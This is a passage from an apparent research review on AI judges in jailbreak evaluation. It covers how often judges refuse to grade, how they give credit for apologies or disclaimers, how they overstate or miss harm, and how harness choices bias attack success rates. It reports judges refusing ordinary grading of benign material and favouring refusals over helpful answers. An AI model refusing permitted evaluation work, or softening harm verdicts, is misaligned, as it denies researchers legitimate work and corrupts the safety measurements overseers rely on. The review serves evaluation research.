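A harness that combined the last two groups would report that Sonnet fails to follow the required format in 41.7% of calls. The correct figure is 22.4%, or 168 of the 751 calls it attempted. That is still bad, but a stricter output format or a better parser might improve it.

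Two further observations suggest that refusals and unreadable replies have separate causes. In the comparison of chatbot responses, Sonnet refused nothing but gave unreadable replies in 43% of completed calls. On the COVID-19 task, 32.7% of replies were unreadable with one set of wordings and 12.2% with the other, while the refusal rate hardly changed. Unreadable replies seem to depend heavily on the instruction, and refusals mostly on the passages.

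When Saffari and Pierri tested models for their audit, many calls that sent full videos to Alibaba's Qwen3-VL-32B failed with error code 413, which means the request was too large. They list these among the blocked calls, but a size-limit error is not evidence of how a judge or its filters treat harmful content.

A judge can also make an error while still returning a readable verdict. Weidener and colleagues had three models sort each response on a scale from full compliance to direct refusal, with an extra label, "non-responsive", for text that is off topic, cut short or empty for reasons other than safety. The label describes the target model's response, so a judge that applies it to a response with real content has made a mistake without refusing to grade. Because the judge still returned a verdict, a count of missing verdicts would not include this mistake.

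Combining several judges can hide such a fault. *RefusalBench* records the label chosen by most of its three judges, and only 1.3% of responses were labelled "non-responsive". This figure does not show how often any single judge used the label. The published agreement scores imply that exactly one judge disagreed with the other two on about 30% of responses. Much of this is presumably ordinary disagreement, such as over how much a cautious answer helps, but it could also include many errors by one faulty judge. Only two judges graded the responses of an NVIDIA model that the researchers added later, so a faulty judge could not be outvoted.

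How non-responsive answers are counted also affects the target's refusal rate. *RefusalBench* counts them as refusals in its methods section, but its main results leave them out and count indirect refusals instead. Across all models, the rate is 30.2% without the non-responsive answers and 31.5% with them. The difference is small because the non-responsive label was rare, but a judge that overused it could make a target model look much safer than it is.

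### Why there is no single refusal rate

The table brings together the counts of judge refusals. The percentages describe different judges reading different material, so their order is not a ranking.

| Study | Judge | Material | Refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Menezes and colleagues | A Claude model | Answers to six safety questions in Portuguese | 12 of 36 (33%) |
| Bellibatlu and colleagues | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Passages from COVID-19 research | 249 of 1,000 (25%) |
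| Bellibatlu and colleagues | Claude Opus 4.7 | The same passages | 5.1% |
| Bellibatlu and colleagues | Claude Haiku 4.5 and 22 judges from other companies | The same passages | None marked by a provider |
| Saffari and Pierri | Gemini 2.5 Flash | TikTok videos, as still frames with text | 64 of about 5,300 (1.2%) |
| Saffari and Pierri | Gemini 2.5 Flash | TikTok videos, in full | 57 of about 5,300 (1.1%) |

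Even for one judge, the overall rate depends on what the test contains. It is a weighted average:

overall refusal rate = sum over subjects of (share of the test on that subject × refusal rate on that subject)

A judge's overall refusal rate depends on the mix of subjects in the test, so it can be low even when the judge often refuses on one of them. Gemini's refusal rates were about 4.8% for nudity and zero for gambling. With the same judge and filters, a test split equally between the two would have a refusal rate of about 2.4%, and a test with one-tenth nudity and the rest gambling would have a rate of about 0.5%. Similarly, the two safety questions that Menezes and colleagues lost are a third of their category but a much smaller share of the full question set.

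The counts also come from fewer independent observations than they seem to. Menezes and colleagues' 12 refusals come from two questions, and grading a hundred more models on those questions would probably add two hundred refusals but no new information about other requests. The usual margin of error for a percentage assumes independent calls, so it would be far too narrow here. Bellibatlu and colleagues also point out that a provider can update a model without announcing it, which could shift all their numbers.

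Published figures may also understate how often judges refuse, because researchers tend to drop the judges that give them the most trouble. Biskupski and Kleber, for example, dropped three OpenAI models because of blocked inputs, so those models do not appear in their results.

The most dangerous material may never reach the judge. Weidener and colleagues included 15 prompts that any well-aligned model should refuse, and collected 1,425 responses to them. They checked these responses with a simple program rather than their three judges, because they expected the outcome to be unambiguous. The program looked for refusal phrases in the first 600 characters of each response. In a check on 150 items from the main test, the program and the judges agreed 97.3% of the time on whether the target had refused. That check did not include the 15 dangerous prompts, so it doesn't show whether the judges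 would have refused to grade the responses to them.

None of the counts in the table covers the case that matters most to a jailbreak evaluator, where a closed judge grades detailed, correct instructions for a weapon, an attack or the abuse of a person. Menezes and colleagues come closest, but they used only six questions and weak target models. Closed judges probably refuse some of the time in this case, since the COVID-19 and TikTok results include refusals on much milder material. The rate can't be estimated from those results, and another judge's rate may not be a good guide, because Haiku and Sonnet differed on identical prompts.

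## Do judges that answer soften their verdicts?

A judge that returns a verdict can still misjudge the response, possibly because of its safety training. A model that has learned to attach warnings to sensitive answers may take a warning in another model's answer as a sign of safety. It may also judge the answer by its subject instead of its content, or approve of refusing for its own sake. These errors affect scores differently, so the table separates them and gives an invented example of each.

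| Distortion | What the judge reads | What the judge returns |
|---|---|---|
| Credit for ethical language (harm understated) | [Ingredients] and [steps] for [dangerous item], then a paragraph urging the reader to act responsibly | "Safe. The response encourages responsible behaviour." |
| Condemnation of a dark subject (harm overstated) | A story about an old chemist who regrets building weapons, with no ingredients or steps | "Harmful. The response is about weapons." |
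| Preference for refusing | Two answers to a question about taking two common medicines together. One repeats the advice on the leaflet, and the other declines because the answer "may be harmful". | "The second answer is better." |

A *softened verdict* understates harm because the judge gives credit for disclaimers, warnings or ethical language. A judge that prefers refusals is still correct to answer "safe" when the target model has plainly refused. The preference matters when a response opens with a refusal and then complies, because the rubric by Souly and colleagues gives a score of 0 to any response the judge marks as a refusal.

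### Credit for an apology or a warning

The clearest evidence comes from an experiment in *Safer or Luckier?* (Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant, 2025). The paper took 4,606 responses to prompts on subjects such as self-harm, misinformation and sexual content, and made a copy of each that began with a sentence apologising for being unable to respond. Eleven judges then compared each original with its altered copy and either chose the safer one or declared a tie. Because the rest of the text is the same, a tie is the right answer.

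The researchers scored each judge from −100 (it always prefers the original) to 100 (it always prefers the copy with the apology). Nine of the eleven judges preferred the apologetic copy, with scores of at least 39, including GPT-4 Turbo at 97, GPT-4o at 83 and Claude 3 Haiku at 67. Of the other two, Command R Plus was almost neutral at −2, and Command R preferred the original, at −49. A closing offer to help with something else, which also often accompanies a refusal, had much less effect on most judges, so politeness alone does not explain the preference for apologies.

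This test probably exaggerates the effect on ordinary grading, because the apology is the only difference between the two texts. In a more realistic version, the judges compared responses from two different models, and the researchers added the apology to every response from one model. That model's win rate rose by 15 percentage points with GPT-4 Turbo as the judge and by 10 with Claude 3 Haiku. In both versions, the judges chose the safer of two responses, whereas a jailbreak judge usually grades one response at a time. The judges are also old, with none released after 2024.

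A judge also softened its verdict in a test run by AI safety institutes and government offices from several countries, led by Singapore. In *Multilingual Joint Testing Exercise*, Vij, Chua and colleagues (2026) gave two open-weight models prompts in ten languages. A third model judged the answers, and human annotators checked its verdicts. In Telugu, the judge accepted a harmful step-by-step answer because it included a discussion of ethics. Under the exercise's criteria, an acceptable response must not enable harm, so the discussion should not have changed the verdict.

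One case can't show how often this happens, and a judge with weak Telugu may recognise a familiar passage about ethics more easily than the instructions around it. Still, judges will often have to grade this kind of answer. Vij and colleagues report responses that mixed warnings with partial or suggestive harmful instructions in at least five of the ten languages, including Mandarin and Malay.

Some rubrics are written to prevent the error. Souly and colleagues instruct the judge to ignore disclaimers. *VoiceAgentBench* (2025), a test of voice assistants that can operate other software, has a similar rule in its prompt for detecting refusals: a response with moral or legal notes is not a refusal if it still helps. Researchers who write such rules expect the error, but the rules may not prevent it.

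An instruction may not be enough. *HarmMetric Eval* (Yang, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) tested nearly 20 grading methods on more than 3,500 pairs of prompts and responses, and checked whether each method scored harmful responses above harmless ones. The language-model judges overrated responses that agree to help but then provide nothing useful, even when their prompts told them to treat such responses as harmless.

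That error overstates harm, the opposite of softening. Judges may make both errors because they give too much weight to a response's framing, such as an apology that makes the text after it look safer or a willing "Sure, here is" that makes it look more dangerous. ROUGE and METEOR, two older measures that compare a text with a reference answer, did better than the language-model judges in this test. However, the test supplied a harmful reference answer for every prompt, which evaluators often lack.

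### A preference for refusing

*AI vs. Human Judgment of Content Moderation* (Pasch, 2025) compares how language-model judges and human users rate refusals. The judges rated ethical refusals, which cite safety or moral concerns, significantly more favourably than the users did. Pasch calls this difference a moderation bias. He found no such gap for technical refusals, which cite a limitation such as a lack of current data.

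The technical refusals work as a control. If judges were just more patient than users with unhelpful answers, they should have rated both kinds of refusal more favourably. But the gap does not show that the judges were wrong, because a user who wanted an answer has a reason to dislike any refusal, while a judge may also consider the risk to other people. The ratings also measure how good a refusal is, not whether a response is harmful, so they cannot be used to estimate how often jailbreak judges soften their verdicts.

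Judges that look for bias can also let refusals pass. In *Refusal Is Not Scored*, Kashif, Sadek and colleagues (2026) gave three small open-weight models prompts about Americans and North Koreans with various mental health conditions. One set asked how the model would feel about situations such as renting the person a room, and a second asked what action to take. Only Llama 3.1 refused. In the first set, it refused 43 of 60 prompts about North Koreans and 20 of 60 about Americans.

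The researchers gave all 154 refusals from the two sets to four small judges and asked whether each showed bias. A Llama judge flagged 17 and a Mistral judge flagged one. Two Gemma judges flagged most of the refusals, but also most of the ordinary answers. Including the refusals made the unequal treatment look smaller. In the first set, the Llama judge flagged answers about North Koreans 2.38 times as often as answers about Americans when refusals were left out, and 2.03 times as often when they were included.

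These judges were not necessarily lenient. A polite refusal usually contains no biased statement, although the Llama judge's explanations named the refusal itself as the harm in 10 of the 17 refusals it flagged. The main problem is that the harm lies in one group receiving more refusals than another, which none of the judges could detect because they read one response at a time.

### Harm overstated

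Judges can also be too strict, or at least stricter than other judges. In *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories*, Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues (2026) had six judges assess answers by GPT-4o-mini. Most of the questions were requests for advice in regulated fields such as finance, or for automated decisions about people. Claude Haiku 4.5 marked most of these answers unsafe and explained that a language model should not give such advice.

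Haiku apparently objected to a model answering the questions rather than to their dark subject matter, since it rated 73% of the questions themselves as safe in a separate task. Whether its verdicts overstate harm depends on how harm is defined. A judge that considers unlicensed financial advice unsafe can consistently reject an answer that another judge accepts as harmless. The study has no human labels to settle which judges were right.

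A better example of a reaction to the subject is the sensitivity to keywords that Cui and colleagues saw in their moderator models.

The six judges agreed more closely on requests about violence, self-harm and crime. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance agreement, they scored 0.60 on whether English answers were safe, against −0.04 for the regulated fields. But GPT-4o-mini had mostly refused the violent requests or answered with standard disclaimers, so the judges were largely agreeing about refusals. The higher score is therefore weak evidence of how they would grade a detailed answer to a violent request.

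### Missed harm

If judges soften their verdicts, they should miss harmful responses that people recognise. Recall measures this as the share of harmful responses that a judge labels harmful, while precision is the share of its "harmful" labels that are correct. Gao (2026), in *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?*, measured both on 596 responses from HarmBench, a widely used set of harmful requests. Three people had labelled each response, and Gao treated the majority label as correct. The last column of the table is calculated from the published rates.

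| Judge | Precision | Recall | Harmful responses found, of about 270 |
|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench's fine-tuned classifier | 0.835 | 0.974 | 263 |
| Phi-3.5-mini, prompted | 0.810 | 0.648 | 175 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, prompted | 0.940 | 0.174 | 47 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, prompted | 0.889 | 0.059 | 16 |

The prompted judges missed a lot of harmful content, but this does not show that they softened their verdicts. All three are small open-weight models, not closed ones. Gao did not tune their prompt and acknowledges that its wording may explain part of the low recall. He also compressed all four models to fit on one graphics card, but checked the effect of compression only for the classifier.

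Refusals to grade could also look like missed harm. The prompt asked for "Yes" or "No", and Gao took the first token of the reply, roughly its first word, as the verdict. He does not say how he counted a reply that began with "I'm sorry". The published rates fit a total of 596 responses for every judge, so he apparently excluded few or no replies. Qwen2.5-3B labelled only about 18 responses harmful, so any refusal to grade almost certainly counted as "not harmful". Its recall of 0.059 could therefore reflect softened verdicts, refusals to grade or a poor grasp of the task.

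Comprehension probably plays some part, since Qwen2.5-7B detected about three times as many harmful responses as its smaller relative. But Phi-3.5-mini did better than both with about half as many parameters as Qwen2.5-7B, so size doesn't explain everything. Gao also found that adding harmless framing around unchanged harmful text often reversed the prompted judges' correct verdicts but rarely the classifier's.

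The classifier's recall is probably lower than 0.974 on other responses, because HarmBench's developers built this set to validate it. *Escaping Alignment* (2026), a study of attacks that try many variations of a prompt, includes a human check of 500 responses from a small model. Of the harmful responses that at least one of two judges flagged, the HarmBench judge flagged 30% and the other judge, Granite, flagged 85%. However, only 14% of all the responses Granite flagged were harmful, compared with 79% for HarmBench. The annotators counted partial or degraded harmful content as harmful, and a judge with a narrower definition would miss much of it.

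Closed judges can do much better than the three that Gao prompted. In *The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States* (2026), GPT-4 agreed with the majority of three experts on 92 of 100 responses. The reported error rates correspond to missing 5 of the 38 harmful responses and wrongly flagging 3 of the 62 harmless ones.

The result is less favourable in *MultiBreak* (2026), a set of jailbreaks that unfold over several turns of conversation. A GPT judge raised fewer false alarms than another judge but agreed less with human labels. If both judges graded the same responses, the GPT judge must have missed more harm. These numbers are not enough to tell whether it gave credit for warnings or misread the responses.

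Recent judges still differ widely. In *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026), four of the five judges each rated between 58.3% and 66.5% of the same 6,840 attempts as harmful, while Gemini 3.8 Flash rated 20.0%. The rates alone don't show whether Gemini understated the harm or the others overstated it.

### One judge, twelve prompts

The wording of the rubric can change verdicts substantially even when the judge stays the same. In *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?*, Zhang (2026) collected responses from six target models to 400 HarmBench requests and had Claude Sonnet 4.6 grade every response with each of 12 prompts. Every prompt defined harm as specific and actionable information that enables the requested behaviour. Half told the judge to assess the response claim by claim, and half asked for one overall assessment. Within each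 half, some prompts gave the judge an expert persona and others used neutral language, with three versions of each combination.

Sonnet called between 13.3% and 37.5% of DeepSeek V3's responses harmful, depending on the judge prompt. Most of the variation came from the prompts' surface wording. Among the prompts with a persona and claim-by-claim grading, one that addressed the judge as "an expert in AI safety assessment" gave 13.3%, and one that addressed it as "a seasoned content safety specialist" gave 33.3%. The judge had the same safety training in every run, so that training cannot by itself explain the difference.

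The swing was also concentrated in requests to reproduce copyrighted text, where the harmful rate across all target models moved by 39.6 points between prompts. No other category moved by more than 5.4 points. The rate moved by 4.3 points for chemical and biological weapons, 3.5 for cybercrime and zero for harassment. Copyright requests made up a quarter of the test, so they could account for about 10 of the roughly 12 points by which the overall average moved. Wording presumably matters most where the definition of harm is unclear, as with a paraphrased song lyric.

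Zhang excluded the 4.6% of verdicts that the software could not read, some of which may have been refusals. The share was similar for every prompt, between 3.6% and 5.4%, so the exclusions are unlikely to have caused the swing. Zhang also recalculated the swings with the missing verdicts counted as safe and then as harmful, and reports that the conclusions held. But this check offers limited reassurance because its starting figures do not match the main results. For the target model GLM-5, the swing is 6.4 points in the check and 18.6 in the main results. The study also has no human labels, so nobody knows which of the 12 prompts was most accurate.

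Published rubrics differ from one another more than Zhang's prompts do, because they also define harm differently. Yang and colleagues reproduce one that defines a violation as following the user's instruction "without any deviation" and completely ignoring the usage guidelines. A judge that applies this literally has a reason to give a lower score to a response that includes a warning with its harmful instructions. The softer verdict would then come from the rubric, and a judge with no safety training might give it too.

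### Is safety training the cause?

A direct test would have two versions of one model, with and without safety training, grade the same human-labelled responses under the same rubric. None of these studies did this, so the evidence for safety training as the cause is indirect.

The apology experiment shows that a refusal sentence can change a verdict when the rest of the text stays the same. Safety training could well cause this, because it teaches models to refuse with an apology and so links apologies with safe answers. But a model could also learn the link from chatbot transcripts in its general training data. Command R and Command R Plus both come from Cohere, where Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant work, yet one penalised the apology and the other was barely affected by it. If Cohere trained both to refuse harmful requests, that training does not reliably produce a preference for apologies.

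Pasch's result fits the safety-training account somewhat better than it fits weak comprehension, because the judges differed from users only on refusals that gave ethical reasons. Poor comprehension of refusals wouldn't obviously lead a judge to favour that kind. But the same gap would appear if the judges and users applied different standards for a good answer, and that difference could come from something other than safety training.

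A second experiment by Zhang allows a rough comparison between judges, in which Sonnet was stricter than both GLM-5 and MiniMax M2 when the wording was the same. GLM-5 called 14.2% of responses harmful on average under four prompts, while Sonnet's published rates for those prompts average about 17%. MiniMax M2 called 8.6% harmful under four prompts for which Sonnet's average was about 11.6%. Sonnet's overall average was only 7.9%, but GLM-5 used only prompts with the third version of the wording, which had produced Sonnet's highest rates. This counts against the idea that Anthropic's safety training made Sonnet unusually lenient, but without human labels it is unclear whether Sonnet found more real harm or overstated it.

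## What do refusals and softened verdicts do to the score?

When a judge returns no verdict, the harness can drop the item, count the response as safe, count it as harmful, send the call again, or switch to another judge. Two teams with the same responses may therefore publish different attack success rates. Softened verdicts lower the score without leaving a gap in the data to show that something went wrong.

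### What harnesses do by default

According to UK AISI's *Scoring Policy*, when the built-in graders return no readable grade, Inspect marks the item as unscored and leaves it out of the average. In the policy's example, there is one correct answer, one incorrect answer, one scoring error and one unreadable grade. If the run continues after the error, Inspect reports an accuracy of 0.5, based only on the first two items. It logs the number of unscored items with the score.

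A refusal in prose therefore removes one item from the sample, but a provider error can stop the whole test, because Inspect by default aborts a run at the first error. According to UK AISI's *Changelog* (2026), since 30 August 2026 Inspect has treated several kinds of OpenAI policy block as a reply cut short by a content filter, instead of failing the item. When the blocked model is the judge, the item presumably goes unscored, so a block that used to stop a test may now only reduce the number of scored items.

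According to *strong_reject.evaluate*, the documentation for Souly and colleagues' StrongREJECT grading software, a researcher can supply a list of judge models, and if one returns an invalid response, the software tries the next. The documented output contains the score and the ratings behind it, but not the name of the model that gave the ratings.

A 2025 version of MLflow, an open-source platform for machine-learning projects, retries judge calls that fail with a content-policy error. Retrying would probably recover few verdicts from a judge like Claude Sonnet 4.5, which mostly refused the same COVID-19 passages under both wordings.

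*ACEA* (Shen, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) describes a platform that sets an automated attacker against a defence. When the platform can't parse the judge's output, it substitutes "conservative default scores". It is unclear whether this means assuming the attack succeeded, to avoid overstating the model's safety, or assuming it failed, to avoid overstating the attack's strength. Each pairing in the main experiments ran for 30 rounds, so one substituted score could change the success rate by 3.3 percentage points.

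In garak, a judge-based detector returns a number from 0 to 1 or an empty value, and garak's *Scan evaluation* gives 0.5 as the default threshold for a successful attack. The documentation has no rule for a judge that refuses to grade. If the refusal is recorded as 0, the response being graded would count as safe, and if it is recorded as an empty value, the response might be left out of the score. Refusals may be rare with garak's default settings, though, because they use Llama-3-70B with a prompt modelled on the one that got Chao and colleagues' Llama judge to grade properly.

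### The bias from dropping refused items

Suppose a target model gives one response to each request, and a share p of the responses is harmful. The judge refuses to grade a share r1 of the harmful responses and a share r0 of the safe ones, and it grades the rest correctly. After the harness drops the refused items, the graded harmful responses make up p(1 − r1) of the original set and the graded safe ones make up (1 − p)(1 − r0). The reported rate is the first quantity divided by the sum of the two:

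reported rate = p(1 − r1) / [p(1 − r1) + (1 − p)(1 − r0)]

If r1 = r0, the refusal terms cancel and the reported rate equals p. Even if the judge refused half of all items, the score would still be right on average, though less precise. If r1 is larger than r0, the reported rate is too low. Statisticians call the missing verdicts *missing not at random* because their absence depends on how harmful the response is. The remaining verdicts are therefore a biased sample, and adding more requests of the same kind doesn't remove the bias.

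The formula is simpler in terms of odds, the number of harmful responses divided by the number of safe ones:

reported odds = true odds × (1 − r1) / (1 − r0)

If the judge refuses to grade half of the harmful responses and none of the safe ones, the measured odds of a harmful response are halved. A true rate of 5% is then measured as 2.6%, and 60% as 42.9%.

If r1 and r0 are the same for every target model, all the odds shrink by the same factor and the models keep their order. The ranking can reverse only if the refusal rates differ between models. This could easily happen if one model gives detailed instructions when it complies and another gives vague ones, because detailed text is more likely to trigger a filter.

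### Two models with 200 responses each

In this invented example, Model A produces 60 harmful responses and the judge refuses to grade 30 of them. Model B produces 40 and the judge refuses to grade 4 of them. The judge grades every safe response, and all the verdicts it returns are correct.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful, with a verdict | 30 | 36 |
| Harmful, judge refused | 30 | 4 |
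| Safe, with a verdict | 140 | 160 |
| **True harmful rate** | **30%** | **20%** |
| Reported rate if the harness drops refused items | 30/170 = 17.6% | 36/196 = 18.4% |
| Reported rate if it counts them as safe | 30/200 = 15% | 36/200 = 18% |
| Reported rate if it counts them as harmful | 60/200 = 30% | 40/200 = 20% |

Model A is easier to break than Model B, but it looks slightly safer when the harness drops the refused items, and safer still when the harness counts them as safe. Counting them as harmful gives the right rates here only because this judge never refused a safe response. In general, that method gives p + (1 − p)r0, which is too high whenever the judge refuses some safe responses.

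The evaluator sees only the verdicts and the number of refusals, so can't tell which method is right, but can calculate *worst-case bounds*, the lowest and highest scores possible when every missing verdict counts first as safe and then as harmful. Model A's rate lies between 15% and 30% and Model B's between 18% and 20%. These ranges overlap, so the data don't determine which model is safer. Model A is less safe if at least 11 of its 30 ungraded responses are harmful and safer if 5 or fewer are, whatever Model B's four missing verdicts would have been.

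The distance between the bounds equals the judge's overall refusal rate on that model's responses. In the TikTok audit, under 2% of verdicts were missing, so the bounds were close enough to be useful. A judge that refused a quarter of the items, as Sonnet 4.5 did with the COVID-19 passages, would leave the bounds 25 points apart.

These bounds do not include sampling error. With 200 responses, a rate of 18% has a margin of error of about 5 points, so a sensible reader would treat 17.6% and 18.4% as equal. The true gap of 10 points would probably have been statistically significant. So refusals may do more damage by hiding real differences than by reversing rankings.

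### A retry can hide the same bias

A retry can repeat either the grading call alone or the whole item. Inspect's built-in graders do not repeat a call just because the grade was unreadable. But UK AISI notes that a separate setting for retrying after errors can rerun the whole item, including the target model's response. An evaluator who turns on this setting and has Inspect raise an error when the judge refuses may therefore get a new response with each retry.

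Suppose the target model complies with each request 30% of the time, and the judge refuses to grade half of the harmful responses and none of the safe ones. When the judge refuses, the harness draws new responses until the judge grades one. Because only harmful responses get replaced, the final score falls to about 17.6%, the same as if the harness had dropped the refused items. But all 200 items have verdicts, so the worst-case upper and lower bounds are equal, and only the record of retries shows the bias.

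### When the request triggers the refusal

The judge may instead react only to the request. This seems to have happened in Menezes and colleagues' test, where the judge refused to grade answers to the same two questions for all six models. Comparisons between models are still fair because every model is missing the same items, but the benchmark no longer covers the topics that the judge refuses, which are likely to be among the most dangerous.

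Suppose a test has 40 requests about weapons and 160 about other subjects, and the judge refuses every item about weapons.

| | Model C | Model D |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful responses to the 40 weapons requests | 24 | 4 |
| Harmful responses to the other 160 requests | 16 | 24 |
| True rate on the full test | 20% | 14% |
| Reported rate without the weapons requests | 10% | 15% |

The reported rates are correct for the 160 requests that remain, and Model D is easier to break on those subjects. But it would be wrong to present 10% and 15% as results for the full test, because Model C does worse on it.

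The overall formula can't distinguish this case from the earlier one. The judge refuses 24 of Model C's 40 harmful responses and 16 of its 160 safe ones, so r1 is 60% and r0 is 10%, even though the judge ignored the responses. To tell the two cases apart, the evaluator has to check whether the judge refused on the same requests for every model.

### Several attempts per request

When any one of several responses can make a request count as a success, a refused verdict usually has the same effect as a verdict of "safe", because the request stays in the count and the harmful response doesn't register. If each attempt succeeds with probability p and refusals are independent from one attempt to the next, the measured success rate after K attempts is

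1 − [1 − p(1 − r1)]^K

If each attempt has a 10% chance of producing a harmful response (p) and the judge refuses to grade half of those responses (r1 = 50%), the measured success rate over 20 attempts falls from 87.8% to 64.2%. More attempts narrow the gap, since the attacker eventually gets a harmful response that the judge grades. They do not help if the request itself makes the judge refuse every time.

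Averages over repeated attempts can also hide missing verdicts. UK AISI gives the example of an item that Inspect runs twice, where one attempt is marked correct and the other is left unscored. By default, Inspect averages the available scores and reports one scored item and no unscored ones. The missing verdict remains in the detailed log, but someone who reads only the summary would think the grading was complete.

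The judge's refusals can also affect the attack itself if the attack queries the judge while it runs. If the harness records a refusal as "not harmful", the attack misses a success and continues. It may then stop at a later, milder response that the judge does grade, or run out of attempts.

### When a second judge fills the gaps

Sending refused items to a second judge avoids missing verdicts but holds those items to a different standard. If the refused items are mostly harmful responses, the second judge's weaknesses affect the most important part of the test.

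Take Models A and B again. The first judge's verdicts are correct, and a second judge grades the 30 and 4 refused responses. If it recognises a share s of harmful responses, the reported rates are

Model A: (30 + 30s) / 200  
Model B: (36 + 4s) / 200

With s = 60%, Model A scores 24% and Model B 19.2%. The models are still in the right order, but the gap between them has shrunk from 10 points to 4.8. The order stays right as long as s is above about 23%, and two of the three small prompted judges in Gao's test had lower recall than that. A fallback judge chosen mainly because it rarely refuses could therefore grade every response the first judge refused to grade and still leave the two models in the wrong order.

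Judges often apply different standards. *When Scanners Lie* (2026) compared evaluators on the output of garak and found high disagreement in 22 of 25 attack categories. Reported vulnerability scores could vary by up to 33% in either direction depending on the evaluator. The study did not look at refusals, but a harness that changes judge partway through a test brings this variation into a single score. The mix of judges also differs between target models. In the example, the second judge grades 15% of Model A's responses and only 2% of Model B's.

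Using a panel of judges does not avoid the problem either. UK AISI's *Model Grading* explains that Inspect accepts a panel's grade only if more than half of all the judges give it, counting those that returned nothing. If one of three judges refuses, the other two must agree. Suppose each of those two correctly identifies 60% of harmful responses, independently of the other. They will disagree on 48% of the harmful responses, which Inspect will leave unscored. Safe responses will rarely go unscored if all three judges grade them and seldom make mistakes. One judge's refusals can therefore cause the panel's verdicts to be missing not at random.

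Inspect adopted the strict majority rule on 2 September 2026. Before that, it used the most common grade and broke ties by the order in which the evaluator listed the judges, so results from older versions may differ even with the same panel.

### Wrong verdicts

A softened verdict changes the score differently, because the item stays in the count with the wrong label. Two error rates describe the effect. Sensitivity is another name for recall. Specificity is the share of safe responses that the judge labels safe. The measured rate combines the harmful responses that the judge finds with the safe ones that it flags by mistake:

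measured rate = p × sensitivity + (1 − p) × (1 − specificity)

With p = 30%, a sensitivity of 0.60 and a specificity of 0.97, the judge correctly flags 18% of all responses as harmful and wrongly flags another 2.1%. The measured rate is 20.1%, about a third below the true rate. A second model with a true rate of 20% would score 14.4%. The models are still ranked correctly, but the gap between them falls from 10 points to 5.7. As with refusals, a judge that is better than chance ranks the models correctly if its error rates are the same for both. If one model adds more disclaimers than the other, and the judge rates responses with disclaimers as less harmful, its sensitivity will differ between the models and the order may change.

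An evaluator who knows the two error rates can solve the formula for p:

p = (measured rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

In the example, this gives 0.171 / 0.57 = 30%. The result depends heavily on the estimates. If the evaluator estimated sensitivity at 0.70 instead of 0.60, the corrected rate would be 25.5%, and at 0.50 it would be 36.4%. Dividing by 0.57 also multiplies the sampling error by about 1.75. If sensitivity and specificity add up to 1, the judge flags harmful and safe responses at the same rate, so no correction is possible.

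Refusals and softened verdicts can push a score down together. Suppose the judge refuses half of Model A's 60 harmful responses, as before, and grades the rest with the error rates above. It correctly flags 18 of the 30 harmful responses it grades and wrongly flags about 4 of the 140 safe ones. After the harness drops the refused items, the reported rate is about 13.1%, less than half the true 30%.

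The worst-case bounds for this case are 11.1% and 26.1%, and the true rate lies outside them. The bounds cover every possible value of the missing verdicts but treat all the others as correct. Publishing them without checking the judge's accuracy may give readers too much confidence in them.

### Why error rates may not carry over

The correction needs error rates that apply to the responses in the test. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) gives a good reason not to take them from an earlier validation study. The researchers sent 100 HarmBench requests to four open-weight models, both plainly and with four kinds of jailbreak. Human annotators then labelled 6,642 of the responses on a scale from 1 to 5. They counted a response that complied with the request as harmful even if it added caveats or disclaimers.

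The researchers compared these labels with the verdicts of four open judges built for safety work. To compare attacks and target models fairly, they used 2,746 responses, half of them harmful, so guessing would be right half the time. On plain requests, HarmBench's classifier was right about 45% of the time for responses from Llama-3.1-8B and 58% for those from Gemma-27B. The attack, the target model and the subject all affected accuracy. Another judge, JailJudge, had trouble even ranking harmful responses above harmless ones, so a badly chosen threshold doesn't fully explain the errors.

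Gao's results for HarmBench's classifier were far better. They imply a specificity of about 0.84 and a divisor of about 0.81 in the correction formula. On a balanced sample, accuracy is the average of sensitivity and specificity, so accuracies of 45% and 58% correspond to divisors of −0.10 and 0.16. An evaluator who used Gao's error rates for these responses would apply a small correction to verdicts that contain almost no information.

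The comparison exaggerates the difference because the researchers had people label only the responses that StrongREJECT's fine-tuned classifier had already flagged as harmful. This saved money, since most attack attempts produce obvious refusals, but it also removed the easy cases. The four judges, whose accuracy was near chance on these flagged responses, would presumably do better on the full output of an attack.

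*A Coin Flip for Safety* lists 1,437 of these flagged responses as harmful and 5,205 as harmless, but gives the shares as 78% and 22%, the reverse of what those counts imply. The counts are probably right, because the paper also reports fewer responses at each higher level of harm. If so, people judged only about 22% of the flagged responses harmful, and the main error here is overstated harm, the opposite of a softened verdict.

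False alarms matter most when an attack makes many attempts. A judge with a specificity of 0.97 wrongly flags 3% of safe responses. If its mistakes are independent, 100 attempts against a model that never complies will produce at least one false success for 95% of requests. Best-of-N, one of the attacks in the study, sends up to 10,000 variations of each request. In one comparison, it had the highest reported success rate but ranked lowest after the researchers corrected for false alarms.

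Their correction multiplies the reported rate by the judge's precision. This removes false alarms but does not add back the harm that the judge missed. In the example with a true rate of 30% and a measured rate of 20.1%, precision is about 0.90, so the corrected rate is 18%. The correction moves the score further from the true rate because it estimates only the harm that the judge found. It suits a judge that flags too much, but it makes the understatement worse when a judge softens its verdicts.

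The researchers also looked for requests on which judges are more reliable. Keeping only the 41 easiest to judge raised average accuracy to 70%, from 57% according to the text or 53% according to a figure caption. Dropping the rest has the same drawback as losing topics to refusals, because the remaining requests may not represent the harms the benchmark was meant to cover. Agreement between judges did not reliably indicate accuracy either, since on several requests the judges were almost unanimous and still contradicted the human labels.

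The study included no closed models as judges, so its accuracy figures don't apply directly to judges such as GPT or Claude. The researchers excluded proprietary models partly because providers often suspended accounts that submitted harmful queries for judgement. The researchers also worried that interrupted runs could bias the selection of results.

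## What do providers' terms say about submitting harmful text?

Providers set out their rules in a usage policy, supplemented by commercial terms and special programmes. Neither OpenAI's nor Anthropic's usage policy directly addresses a researcher who pastes a harmful response into a grading prompt. Both forbid related activities in broad language, so the researcher has to work out which clauses apply. *A Coin Flip for Safety* raises concerns about suspensions, but a suspension does not prove that grading harmful text breaks a provider's rules.

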